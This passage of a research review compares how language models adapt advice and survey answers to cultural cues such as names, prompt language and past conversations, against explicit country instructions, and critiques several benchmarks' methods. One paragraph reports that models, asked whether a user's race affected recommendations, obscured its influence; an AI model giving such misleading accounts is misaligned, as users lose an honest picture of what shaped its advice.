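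When models had to pick the implied values from 15 options, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.814 and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.809, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Three people who did 25 of the stories averaged 0.768. Identifying the exact attitude to a given statement was harder, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.635 and the people 0.689. Many of the model's errors were about degree, such as choosing "neither agree nor disagree" instead of "agree", and its score rose to 0.837 when Liu and colleagues merged similar options. In the hardest task, models had to name the values without options. DeepSeek-R1 recovered about 74 percent of them, according to an LLM judge that gave half marks for vague answers.

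Models from early 2025 could infer values from conversations about as well as a small group of people could. CQ-Bench doesn't test whether models can use those values, for example to advise one of the characters.

### Norms in health conversations

The closest thing to a full comparison on values is *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026), which concerns health advice. It takes values and related norms from profiles of Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese culture, and creates ten fictional users for each culture. Each user holds or rejects each value at random. For example, the Afghan norm that a person may hesitate to ask questions depends on two values: respect for authority and hierarchy, and politeness and harmony. A user who holds both values follows the norm, and one who rejects both avoids it. If a user holds only one, the norm doesn't count. Two users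 with the same background may therefore need opposite advice, so a model can't do well by guessing the culture and applying a stereotype.

Each user has a history of 18 conversations with an assistant, three of them about health. Some norms, such as reluctance to discuss reproductive health, show only in the user's style. Users mention practices more directly, such as deferring to their elders. They never say where they are from, though their messages retain greetings such as "Namaste". The tested model then answers one of 52 questions from real health forums, which makes 3,120 combinations of user and question. GPT-5.2 writes a checklist of ways to accommodate each user's norms and marks the replies against it.

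The table shows how often replies accommodated the norms that users followed. The last column gives the relative sensitivity, with the stated norms as the explicit condition.

| Model | No context | Conversations | Conversations plus prompt to look for cultural cues | Norms stated | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.3% | 22.2% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1% | 4.9% | 10.5% | 26.7% | 0.11 |
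| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 23.7% | 0.10 |
| Llama 90B | 1.8% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 14.5% | 0.06 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1.4% | 6.2% | 6.4% | 0.9% | None |

For four of the models, the conversations had 6 to 16 percent of the effect of stating the norms. These ratios are low even though stating the norms worked poorly, which tends to raise them. Qwen has no meaningful ratio because it often produced long reasoning and no final answer when given extra context. As in CAPRI, a prompt to look for cultural cues helped, but here it brought GPT-5.2 and Gemini only about a third of the way to their scores with stated norms.

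The models seem far better at suiting users who avoid a norm than users who follow it. GPT-5.2 suited users who avoid a norm 52 percent of the time with the conversations and 47 percent of the time with no information about the user, so most of that score reflects its default. For example, advice that never mentions elders will suit someone who doesn't want elders involved. Varadarajan and colleagues attribute the pattern to a Western default, which is plausible, but any reply that leaves most customs unmentioned would also produce it. They also found that replies suited users less well the more norms those users followed, which is almost inevitable when models rarely accommodate norms and often avoid them by default.

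The marking is a weak point. GPT-5.2 created the conversation histories, wrote the checklists and marked the answers, including its own. On a sample of 50 replies, its marks agreed with those of two human annotators 64 and 62 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74 percent of the time. A rise of two or three points is small compared with errors of that size. The conversations did raise the score for all five models, which is somewhat reassuring.

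### What a name does

A user's name is a cultural cue, and it is the most common single item in ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI research cited in *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told models the user's name, using 900 first names from 30 countries, and asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. They used an LLM judge to measure how often answers favoured the culture associated with the name, then subtracted the rate when no name was given.

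The effect varied widely by country. Korean and Russian names raised the rate by 40 to 50 percentage points in Llama 3, while Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names slightly lowered it in some models. Averaged over four open models, the share of clothing answers that favoured a culture rose from 7.1 to 12.1 percent. A model that suggests a hanbok to someone called Ji-woo has reacted to the name, but it might still give everyone the same advice about bosses and parents.

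*Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis by Jaisnav Rajesh, compares how names and explicit country prompts affect the values eight models express, across eight countries. It uses the Inglehart–Welzel framework, which places societies on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Country prompts often brought answers closer to the country's actual position, but how well they worked varied greatly between models and countries. Sometimes the distance shrank even though the answers had moved in the wrong direction. Names also influenced the answers, but less reliably, and their effects were unrelated to those of the country prompts. If that holds generally, we can't predict how a model will react to a name from how well country prompts steer it.

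Another problem is that a name may change an answer for reasons unrelated to the group it suggests. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, studied this with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. They used names, earlier conversations, dialect or an explicit label to signal that an American user was Black or White, and recorded how each signal changed the answer to each question.

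Different signals for the same group often had different effects. Across questions, the changes caused by names correlated at 0.84 with those caused by labels, but the changes caused by African American dialect correlated at only about 0.49 with those caused by other signals. The changes caused by Black and White names correlated at about 0.99, so adding a name seems to have mattered much more than whether the name was Black or White.

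This is a serious problem for studies that compare a cue only with a neutral prompt. A researcher who tests the strict office should also test a description, of similar length, of an informal office where juniors interrupt the director and everyone uses first names. If both descriptions make the advice more deferential by the same amount, the model is reacting to something other than the office's attitude to hierarchy.

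### No full test of power distance or individualism

Literature searches found no study that puts a cue about power distance or individualism into a prompt and also includes both a neutral condition and an explicit instruction. Such a study may exist, but the best-known work lacks at least one of these elements.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* comes close to testing this for individualism. It scores advice on ten dilemmas, including one about challenging a manager, and has an English baseline with no country named. But its only cultural signals are the prompt's language and a country label, and it never instructs a model to answer from a culture's viewpoint. Varadarajan and colleagues include all the necessary conditions, but they score how well replies fit a mixture of health norms. Even the Afghan norm about asking questions combines hierarchy with politeness, and the main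 results don't include a separate score for it.

So the ratios of 0.06 to 0.16 from health advice may not apply to power distance. A description of a strict office might have more effect because it is directly relevant to the employee's question, whereas a remark about elders in an old conversation may have little to do with a rash. But the description might have less effect if models strongly tend to recommend tactful honesty.

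### Should a model adapt at all?

Varadarajan and colleagues treat a failure to adapt as a lack of competence. They argue that people rarely state their culture or beliefs, so an assistant that waits for them to do so will give many of them advice that doesn't fit their lives. For example, a patient whose family makes medical decisions together may get little use from a reply that assumes the patient decides alone.

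Ignoring cues also favours some users over others, because the default answers suit them better. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to recommend American universities and neighbourhoods. White users got similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. Black, Hispanic and Asian users had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that matched their group to the same degree. They may not have wanted such a match, since someone looking for a university may care about its fees and courses and not at all about the share of students of their own race.

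The same study also gives evidence against adapting. Recommendations changed when users mentioned things associated with a racial group, though less than when users stated their race. Dialect alone sometimes changed the reasons models gave. For applicants with the same grades and worries about cost, models wrote more about lenient admissions if the dialect suggested the applicant was Hispanic, and more about part-time work if it suggested the applicant was Black. When users asked whether their race had played a part, the models' replies obscured its influence.

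Names are an especially poor basis for such guesses. Pawar and colleagues note that migrants and their children may have names from one culture but have grown up in another, and that some families adopt common Western names. Names may still be less harmful than labels in some uses. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that signalling a group by last name could make role-played characters less stereotyped, but it also calls names "ethically fraught".

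Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, argue that a model should remember what users say about themselves and otherwise stay neutral, even if a user's interests fit a stereotype. The three small models they tested often did neither. A model could come to treat a user as a woman after he had said he was male and then discussed hobbies such as clothing design. Users will find it harder to correct a wrong guess if it can override what they have stated directly.

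Even a correct guess about someone's group may be little help in predicting that person's values. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to WVS questions with those of 1,000 real respondents. Adding a profile with the respondent's age, education, job and similar details brought the answers closer to the respondent's own in five of seven models. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 81 percent of respondents, its answers were closer to the typical answers of the respondent's group than the respondent's own answers were. The rate among people is about 50 percent.

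Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, though some of it is to be expected when predicting from a profile. If you know only a stranger's age, education and job, your best guess will be near the group's average. Guessing this way is much more troubling when giving advice, because a person who differs from the group gets advice suited to someone else.

When the researchers replaced the profile with an invented conversation about the respondent's career, GPT-5.1's rate fell to 32 percent. They see this as a partial remedy, but the correlation with the respondent's own answers also fell, to 0.539, which is lower than with no information. The conversations moved GPT-5.1 away from the group but no closer to the individual. Career conversations did better than no information for only three of the seven models.

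Researchers don't agree on the right behaviour even when users state their country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, find it unclear whether a model should adjust its answers to a country label. In their tests, when the user's country was stated in a local language, GPT-5.4's answers to WVS questions moved by 0.166 from its default answers in English, on a scale from 0 to 1, but ended up only 0.007 closer to the answers of people in that country.

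The case for adapting is much stronger when the cue describes the user's circumstances than when it is only a Korean-sounding name, which doesn't show what the user's workplace is like. If an employee explains that juniors never contradict the director, any sensible adviser would take that into account, perhaps by suggesting that the employee raise an objection privately instead of in the meeting.

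Kantharuban and colleagues want chatbots to disclose when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation. The chatbot could simply tell the employee, "I'm assuming that speaking up in public would cause trouble for you." If the assumption is wrong, the employee can correct it before acting on the advice.

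## Does the language of a prompt shift values as much as naming a country?

Suppose the employee who has spotted a mistake in a manager's plan asks for advice in Hindi. The language suggests that the employee is Indian, but the message doesn't say so. If the advice is more deferential than it would have been in English, would adding "I am from India" to an English prompt have had the same effect? To find out, researchers ask each question in English and in the local language, with and without the country's name.

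*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* applies this design to advice on personal dilemmas. The table gives its average scores for India, on a scale from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

| | No country named | "I am from India" |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.05 |
| Hindi | 3.15 | 2.93 |

Changing only the language from English to Hindi lowers the score by 1.08, and adding only the country label lowers it by 1.18. Once the message contains the label, however, changing the language lowers the score by just 0.12 more. Together the two changes lower it by 1.30, less than the 2.26 expected if they worked independently. Their effects probably overlap because both indicate that the user is Indian. The measured effect of language may therefore be much smaller in a study whose prompts always name the country than in one whose prompts never do.

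A prompt's language also identifies a culture less clearly than a country's name does. A message in Portuguese could come from Brazil or Portugal. Translation can change what a question means, the model may handle Hindi less well than English, and a language's polite forms can make the same advice sound more deferential. Any comparison between languages mixes these effects with what the model associates with each culture.

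### Surveys in 11 languages

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey questions, 24 from the VSM13 and 39 from the WVS, to ten models in 11 languages, each paired with one country. The tests ran between November 2024 and April 2025, so the models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The translations are more careful than in most such studies, because Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used the surveys' official versions where these existed, and native speakers checked and corrected the prompts.

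The researchers compared three kinds of prompt: one in the local language that asked the model to answer as a human, one in the local language that asked it to answer as, say, a Turkish person, and one in English that asked it to answer as a Turkish person. They dropped a fourth kind, which gave no perspective, because models kept switching between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any.

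The table gives average correlations from the preprint *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025). A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's scores vary across the 11 countries in the same pattern as people's scores.

| Measure | Local language | Local language, country's perspective | English, country's perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six VSM13 dimensions | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Power distance | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
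| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 23 WVS questions | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

With only 11 countries, a single correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant, so the figure for any one model and dimension is unreliable. The overall pattern is much more reliable. On the VSM13, all ten models matched the countries' values best when told in English to take the country's perspective, and worst when prompted in the local language without that instruction. Combining the instruction with the local language made the match worse than using the instruction in English.

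Changing the prompt's language still shifted the answers about as much as naming a country did, but the shifts from language had little to do with how people in the corresponding countries differ. Relative to their average, answers to the VSM13 questions varied more between languages (0.21) than between nationalities named in English prompts (0.15). On the WVS, the figures were 0.16 for languages and 0.18 for nationalities.

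On power distance, for example, Hofstede scores China at 80 and Germany at 35. On a scale centred on zero, the models averaged 0.00 when prompted in Chinese and 0.12 when prompted in German, which reverses Hofstede's order. When prompted in English to take the perspective of a person from one of the two countries, they averaged 0.16 for the Chinese perspective and 0.01 for the German one, which matches it.

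Some of the variation between languages may come from the translations. The official German version of a WVS question about casual sex asks, roughly, about intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. A model could rate that as less acceptable than casual sex even if it had learned nothing about German culture. German respondents also answered the longer wording, so where a model's answers match theirs, the shared wording could be part of the reason.

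Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also compared the models' profile of answers across the 23 WVS questions with each country's. The average correlation was 0.47 when the prompt only used the local language, 0.55 when it asked for the country's perspective in English, and 0.57 when it asked for that perspective in the local language, so adding the local language brought almost no gain. With every type of prompt, the models' answers mostly stayed closest to those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. When told in English to answer as an Indian person, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians and 0.72 with those of Americans. They matched Indians better, at 0.57, when told to answer as an Arab person.

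### A dispute over English and Chinese

Language alone did best on individualism. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.79, about as high as with the explicit instruction, though for Mistral and Qwen it was negative. This fits the best-known claim for an effect of language. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) found that GPT gave more "interdependent" answers in Chinese than in English. Interdependence means valuing harmony and ties to others over personal goals, which is close to collectivism. GPT also reasoned more "holistically" in Chinese, for example by explaining people's behaviour more by their situation and less by their character.

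MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), a summary from two of the researchers' own university, reports that the team collected 100 answers per measure in each language and found the same pattern in ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. In Chinese, the models were also more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about the family's future over one about the customer's own future. When the researchers told GPT in English to take the role of a Chinese person, its answers shifted in the same direction as when they prompted it in Chinese.

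Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, object that most of the study's tasks had only 4 to 12 items. They wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four experiments and tested eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. None of the experiments showed an overall effect of language. Language did affect some models' answers in some experiments, such as GPT's in two of the four, but no model showed the effect consistently.

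Sun and Wang could not repeat the original study exactly because its authors had not released their items and prompts. They also set the temperature to 0 and asked for reasons with each answer, which may change how a model responds. In one experiment, they told the models, in both languages, to answer as an average Chinese person. This tests whether language matters once the prompt has named the country, the same comparison in which India's score moved by only 0.12. Finding no overall effect in that experiment is not evidence against an effect of language alone.

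The critique shows that the effect doesn't carry over reliably to new items and models, but language may still influence some of them.

### Advice in nine countries

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata gave ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two LLM judges, which agreed only moderately, scored the 840 answers. The 30 answers to English prompts without a label averaged 4.23. The other 810 cover nine countries under three conditions.

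| Country | Local language only | English with label | Local language with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.63 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.77 | 3.87 |
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.78 | 3.77 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.02 | 4.27 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.40 | 4.15 |
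| Average | 3.94 | 3.71 | 3.74 |

On average, the local language lowered the score by 0.29 and the label by 0.52. India accounts for much of this. Excluding India and Nigeria, where the language doesn't change, the decreases are 0.22 and 0.44. Adding the local language to the label made almost no difference on average.

Jeripity Venkata ran the English prompts without a label only for the United States. This matters little, because the prompts name no country and their text would be the same for everyone. The judges' instructions are a bigger problem. They always name the user's country, even when the tested model's prompt doesn't, and they leave out the dilemma. The judges therefore rated the baseline as advice to an American and the Hindi answers as advice to an Indian, so part of the difference between the two could come from the judges' own associations with India.

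Nigeria's "local language" prompt is the same English text as the American baseline, but the judges believed the user was Nigerian. The scores were still close, at 4.17 and 4.23, so this belief seems to have mattered little here. It could matter more when the judges are reading Hindi or Japanese.

Comparing the two languages with the label present avoids the American baseline, and here the local language lowered Claude's score by 0.144 and raised Gemini's by 0.139 and GPT-5.4's by 0.094. Jeripity Venkata concludes that language pushes Claude and Gemini in opposite directions and does not affect GPT-5.4. But the effects are small, and the p-values for Claude (0.017) and Gemini (0.034) are both above 0.0167, the usual threshold after correcting for three models. GPT-5.4's shift was also closer to Gemini's than to zero.

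Gemini gave more individualist advice in the local languages than in English only when the prompt named the country. The country label alone moved it further towards collectivism than the label and local language together. Without a label, all three models gave more collectivist advice in the local languages than in the English baseline. Gemini shifted most, by 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for Claude and 0.32 for GPT-5.4.

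The dilemma about a manager also shows how hard it is to write a neutral version. In every condition, the user says that open objections seem disrespectful at their workplace and could damage their career, and that colleagues advise silence. This is much like the description of the strict office, so every prompt contains a cue about hierarchy, whatever the user's language or country.

### Where the gaps come from

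The study's headline result is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the values of people in the users' countries. This depends on "anchors", which are country averages from the WVS converted to a scale from 1 to 5:

Anchor = 1 + 4(x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is a country's average answer. According to the paper, min and max are the ends of the question's answer scale. If so, an anchor of exactly 1 or 5 would mean that everyone surveyed in that country gave that answer. Yet each of the five questions has a country at exactly 1.00 or 5.00, and two have both. On the question labelled "attitudes to authority", China is at 1.00 and Mexico is at 5.00.

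The calculation almost certainly used the lowest and highest country averages instead. On three of the questions, these ten countries reach only one end of the scale, so the full set of countries was probably larger.

Suppose people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 4, and the country averages range from 2 to 3. Using the ends of the answer scale gives the lowest and highest countries anchors of 2.33 and 3.67, while using the range of country averages gives them anchors of 1 and 5. If a model's advice scores 4 in both countries, the gaps are 1.67 and 0.33 by the first method, but 3 and −1 by the second. The second method exaggerates the differences between countries and makes the advice seem too collectivist for the highest country.

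The scale's upper limit of 5 is a likely explanation for the study's most surprising result, that the models treated Japanese users as more collectivist than they are. Japan's reported gap is −0.43, the only negative one. But its anchor is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, so the gaps for those four can't be positive. The advice for Japan scored 3.68 on average, close to the 3.65 for China and 3.69 for Mexico. Jeripity Venkata checked the result by removing three dilemmas on marriage and gender, but two of the four with an anchor of 5.00 remained.

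The models may still hold a stereotype of Japan, since naming the country in an English prompt lowered the score by 0.73, but the anchors can't show that this shift was wrong. Hofstede's older individualism scores are 46 for Japan and 91 for the United States, so more collectivist advice for Japanese users would be in the expected direction.

Nigeria has the opposite problem. Its anchor is 1.00 or 1.09 for four dilemmas, so almost any advice will look too individualist. Nigeria's gap of 1.85 is the largest in the study. The paper describes India's gap of 0.82 as the other large one, but its tables imply larger gaps of about 1.19 for Russia, 1.16 for China and 0.89 for Brazil.

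The anchors also may not measure what their labels suggest. The study labels question 31 as "obedience" and uses it for a dilemma about an eldest child who wants to move abroad, but in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue entry for the German data, question 31 is whether men make better business executives than women. On the question labelled as attitudes to divorce, the anchors for Americans and Germans are slightly less individualist than those for Indians, which is hard to believe.

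The statistical test also makes the result look more precise than it is, because it treats all the answers as independent even though they share ten dilemmas and ten countries. This makes a significant result easier to get, although the paper argues that it makes the test stricter. For Claude, the test statistic falls from 10.8 to between 3.86 and 6.81 when the analysis allows for shared dilemmas or countries. The gap remains significant, but this correction doesn't address the problem with the anchors.

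The study is therefore weak evidence that models are too individualist for their users. Its comparisons of language and label are more useful because they compare the advice scores directly, without the anchors.

### Pictures of China

*Whose Values Are Generated?* studies a similar question in text-to-image systems. The researchers used a language model to turn the *CDEval* dilemmas into scene descriptions that don't specify any values, such as "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom". The picture could show pupils waiting with raised hands while the teacher leads, or a teacher leaning in to listen to a pupil.

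Two other models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, then looked for wording that would force a faithful picture towards one pole of any dimension, and had to quote the words responsible. For example, a person "indulging in their favorite dessert" has to look indulgent. The researchers checked the flagged scenes by hand and removed 180 of the 2,953. They used 160 of the remaining scenes for each dimension.

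To score a picture, three models list what they see in it that supports either pole. Three verifiers then check whether each item is really in the picture and whether it supports the pole. A picture supports a pole if at least two verifiers agree that it does. The score for a set of pictures is:

S = (high only − low only) / (high only + low only + both)

Each term is a number of pictures, excluding those that support neither pole. If 20 pictures support only high power distance, 70 support only low power distance and 10 support both, the score is −0.50.

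Five members of the researchers' laboratory reviewed 20 of the pictures. The automatic judgments agreed with the majority of reviewers 80 percent of the time overall, but only 75 percent on power distance and 67.5 percent on individualism, the two lowest rates among the six dimensions. None of the 20 pictures came from GPT-Image-2 or Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6-Flash, two of the six systems in the main results. The scores for single pictures are therefore unreliable, though a shift that appears in all six systems is harder to dismiss.

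Changing the prompt from English to Chinese, with no country named, moved no dimension by more than 0.09 on average. Changing the named country from the United States to China had a much larger effect. In Chinese prompts, it raised power distance by 0.28 and lowered individualism by 0.18, both slightly smaller changes than in English. All six models moved in these directions, but most kept the same overall leaning on each dimension. Across the English and Chinese prompts, their power distance scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.79, well towards the low end.

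To compare the effects of language and place, the study also used Chinese prompts that asked for a scene in the United States. Naming the United States lowered power distance by 0.13 compared with a Chinese prompt that named no place. In English, this made little difference. Perhaps a Chinese prompt suggests a Chinese setting to some extent, and naming the United States removes that suggestion.

However, "Set the scene in China" specifies what the picture should contain, so following it doesn't mean the system has taken up the user's values. With this cue, Google's Nano Banana 2 drew a guest bowing slightly and offering a gift with both hands to an older host in a Zhongshan suit. Without it, the model drew a guest and host talking face to face. The bow raises the power distance score, but it may come more from a stock image of China than from values about how guests should treat their hosts.

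### Why the results differ

The survey study and the advice study both include China, so their results allow a direct comparison between changing the prompt's language and naming the country. The table shows how far each score moved from the English version with no country named. The two studies use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Measure | Chinese only | China named, in English | Chinese, with China named |
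|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: individualism | −0.11 | −0.33 | −0.24 |
| Survey: power distance | −0.06 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Advice: individualism | −0.28 | −0.73 | −0.73 |

On individualism, the relative sensitivity to language is 0.33 in the survey and 0.38 in the advice. These figures are surprisingly close for such different tests, though they cover only China and neither study reports an error margin for them. On power distance, prompting in Chinese lowered the score slightly, while naming China raised it. A researcher's conclusion would therefore depend on the dimension tested, since language looks like a weaker version of the country's name on individualism but seems to have little in common with it on power distance.

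The studies disagree partly because they count different things as an effect. Lu and colleagues compared two languages and counted a change in the expected direction. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté wanted the model's differences between 11 countries to match the differences between people from those countries, which is much harder. A model can become more collectivist in Chinese, as Lu and colleagues found, and still put the 11 countries in the wrong order.

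Language also affects each test differently. In a survey, translation changes the question and the labels on the answer scale, and the model replies with a single number, so a small change in wording can move the whole result. In advice, the model writes its reply in the user's language, with that language's usual forms of politeness, and the judge has to separate these from the position the model takes. A picture contains little or no language. Some image systems also rewrite the prompt before drawing, which may remove traces of the original language. In one case, the rewriting replaced a choice between a family celebration and a personal plan with a person standing joyfully on a mountain. It dropped the family, and the picture changed from collectivist to individualist.

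The studies also name the country in different ways. The survey prompts tell the model to answer as a Chinese person, the advice prompts only mention that the user is from China, and the image prompts ask for a scene in China. Because the survey's instruction is more forceful than a mention of the country, the effect of language should look smaller by comparison in the survey study, even if it is the same size in every study.

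## Is an explicit instruction a sound baseline?

Relative sensitivity is a cue's effect divided by an instruction's effect, on the assumption that the instruction shows how far a model's answers can move. If training has left the model bad at following such instructions, even a weak response to a cue will look strong by comparison. A model may also follow an instruction to answer as a Japanese person and still give answers that few Japanese people would give.

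### Training towards one pole

Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant, favours some answers over others. Dierking and colleagues tested whether this changes only a model's default or also its ability to take another view on request. They used the *CDEval* dilemmas to train twelve copies each of Llama-3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4, with one copy for each pole of the six dimensions.

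Each copy was trained on about 220 to 250 questions, in three passes. Another 1,536 questions were held out for testing, including every question on work and family. A copy trained to defer to teachers and doctors was therefore asked about bosses and grandparents only in the test.

A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the high-pole action when told to follow the high pole and the low-pole action when told to follow the low pole. A model that always recommends deference would seem to obey every instruction to defer, so it would score 50 percent if the two instructions were scored separately. Under the joint rule it scores zero. A model that chose at random would meet this rule on a quarter of the questions. The same rule applied to recognition, where the model had to say which action fits a described pole.

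The table gives the results for Llama-3.1, averaged over its twelve copies.

| Share of test questions | Before training | After training towards one pole | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the right action for both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The default starts at 50 percent because averaging over copies with opposite targets cancels out any initial leaning.)

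After 48 of roughly 1,300 to 1,500 training steps, the share of questions on which Llama followed both instructions had already fallen to 27 percent. On the rest, it chose the trained pole under both instructions. The results were almost the same for work and family as for the topics it had trained on.

A fixed default doesn't have to come with this loss. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The default moved almost completely to the trained pole at every training strength, but steerability stayed above 80 percent at the mildest strength and fell below 25 percent at the strongest.

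Nor does it take unanimous training data to move the default. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then trains to earn high rewards. A penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. For two possible answers, the ideal result of this training is:

New odds = old odds × exp(βΔ)

Here Δ is the difference in reward between the answers, and β grows as the penalty weakens. The typical reward gap in favor of high power distance was 0.42 when all the simulated annotators preferred it, 0.23 when 75 percent did and 0.01 when 55 percent did. With β at 20, these gaps would multiply the odds by about 4,400, 99 and 1.2. Actual training at that setting fell well short of this ideal. At the strongest setting, though, a 75 percent majority moved the default about as far as unanimity did, to 93 percent compared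 with 92 percent.

Dierking and colleagues don't present their copies as typical of released models, whose training mixes many aims. However, there is evidence of a similar problem in released models. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models are harder to steer than the same models before that tuning. Its tests mostly measure how well a model picks up a person's or task's pattern from examples, so they don't show how well any particular model follows an instruction to respect hierarchy.

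### Can't or won't?

Most of the copies' failures to follow instructions were "can't" failures, in which the model also failed to recognise the right action. Further training on recognition questions alone, with no steering instructions, restored steerability. The trained default weakened most in the copy trained towards short-term orientation, where it fell to 35 percent.

Dierking and colleagues avoid claiming that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may have helped with the other.

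Their own figures also suggest that failing the recognition test is weak evidence that a model can't adopt a view. Before any training, Llama followed both instructions on 88 percent of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76 percent, so on at least 12 percent of all questions it followed both instructions despite failing to recognise the right action. The gap was larger when the researchers repeated the experiment with American survey questions, replacing the two poles with the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Before training, the model passed the steering test on 46 percent of these questions and the recognition test on 13 percent. Training towards one group then raised the recognition score to 33 percent, while the steering score fell to 31 percent.

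The free-text results also suggest that "can't" shouldn't be taken too literally. The final copies almost never chose the opposite option from a list, but they could still argue for it in their own words. The LLM judge scored answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully matches the requested pole. When told to argue for the pole opposite to its training, Llama averaged 6.28 before that training and 5.12 after it.

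The collapse and recovery in steerability both seem real, at least for choices between listed options. Some trained copies gave almost no probability to the letters A and B, which leaves little to compare, but steerability was at most 0.9 percent even in the six copies that kept at least 80 percent of their probability on the letters. After the recognition training, steerability averaged 95 percent in the five copies with at least half their probability on the letters.

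### How a weak instruction flatters a cue

The next table shows the earlier model, which deferred in 24 of 100 scenarios by default, alongside two invented versions that follow instructions less well.

| Version | Neutral | With cue | With instruction | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Weaker response to the instruction | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
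| Weaker response to both | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The second version responds to the cue as strongly as the original, but its relative sensitivity is two and a half times as high. The third responds only half as strongly as the original, yet has the same relative sensitivity as the second. A developer who reported only this ratio could present either version as an improvement.

One-sided training can also lower the ratio. In Dierking and colleagues' free-text tests, a rating of 7 marks the pole that the training opposed. Before training, Llama's default averaged 4.00, and an instruction to argue for that pole raised the rating to 6.28, a shift of 2.28 points. After training, the default averaged 1.91 and the instructed answers averaged 5.12, a shift of 3.21 points. Llama followed the instruction less fully than before, but the shift was larger because the default had moved so far from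 that pole. A cue that shifted the rating by half a point would have a relative sensitivity of 0.22 before training and 0.16 after it. With listed options, the same training removed nearly all of the shift from the explicit instruction, so the ratio would be very large or meaningless.

A researcher who tests a cue in written advice needs to test the explicit instruction in written advice too. It also helps to instruct the model towards each pole of the dimension and report both where the answers end up and how far they moved.

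With forced choices, another option is to use only the scenarios in which the model follows both instructions. Every answer under the high-pole instruction then counts as high, so the ratio becomes:

Relative sensitivity = (C − N) / (1 − N)

As before, N and C are the shares of high-pole answers without and with the cue. If the model chooses the high pole in 25 percent of these scenarios without the cue and 40 percent with it, its relative sensitivity is 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. A failed instruction can no longer inflate the figure. However, the remaining scenarios may be unusually easy to influence, and two models can only be compared on scenarios that both pass. At the 0.9 percent average for the trained Llama copies, only two or three of the 264 power distance test questions would remain.

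### Why the explicit shift isn't a maximum

Even a model that follows instructions well may be able to move further than a particular prompt takes it. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, compared a country label with a direct change to a model's activations. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into many separate features, some of which have an obvious meaning such as tea or olive oil. From 4,334 statements about 22 countries, they found the features that best indicated which country a statement was about. For each country, they averaged the activity of these features, subtracted the average for the other countries and converted the difference into a vector v. They then added it while the model was writing:

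h′ = h + αv

Two LLM judges compared pairs of texts from Gemma-2-9B, one written after the model's activations were changed and the other prompted with "I am from" and the country's name. They found the altered model's writing more faithful to the target culture in 48 percent of cases and less faithful in 24 percent, and the rest were ties. The country label had therefore not brought out everything the model could produce.

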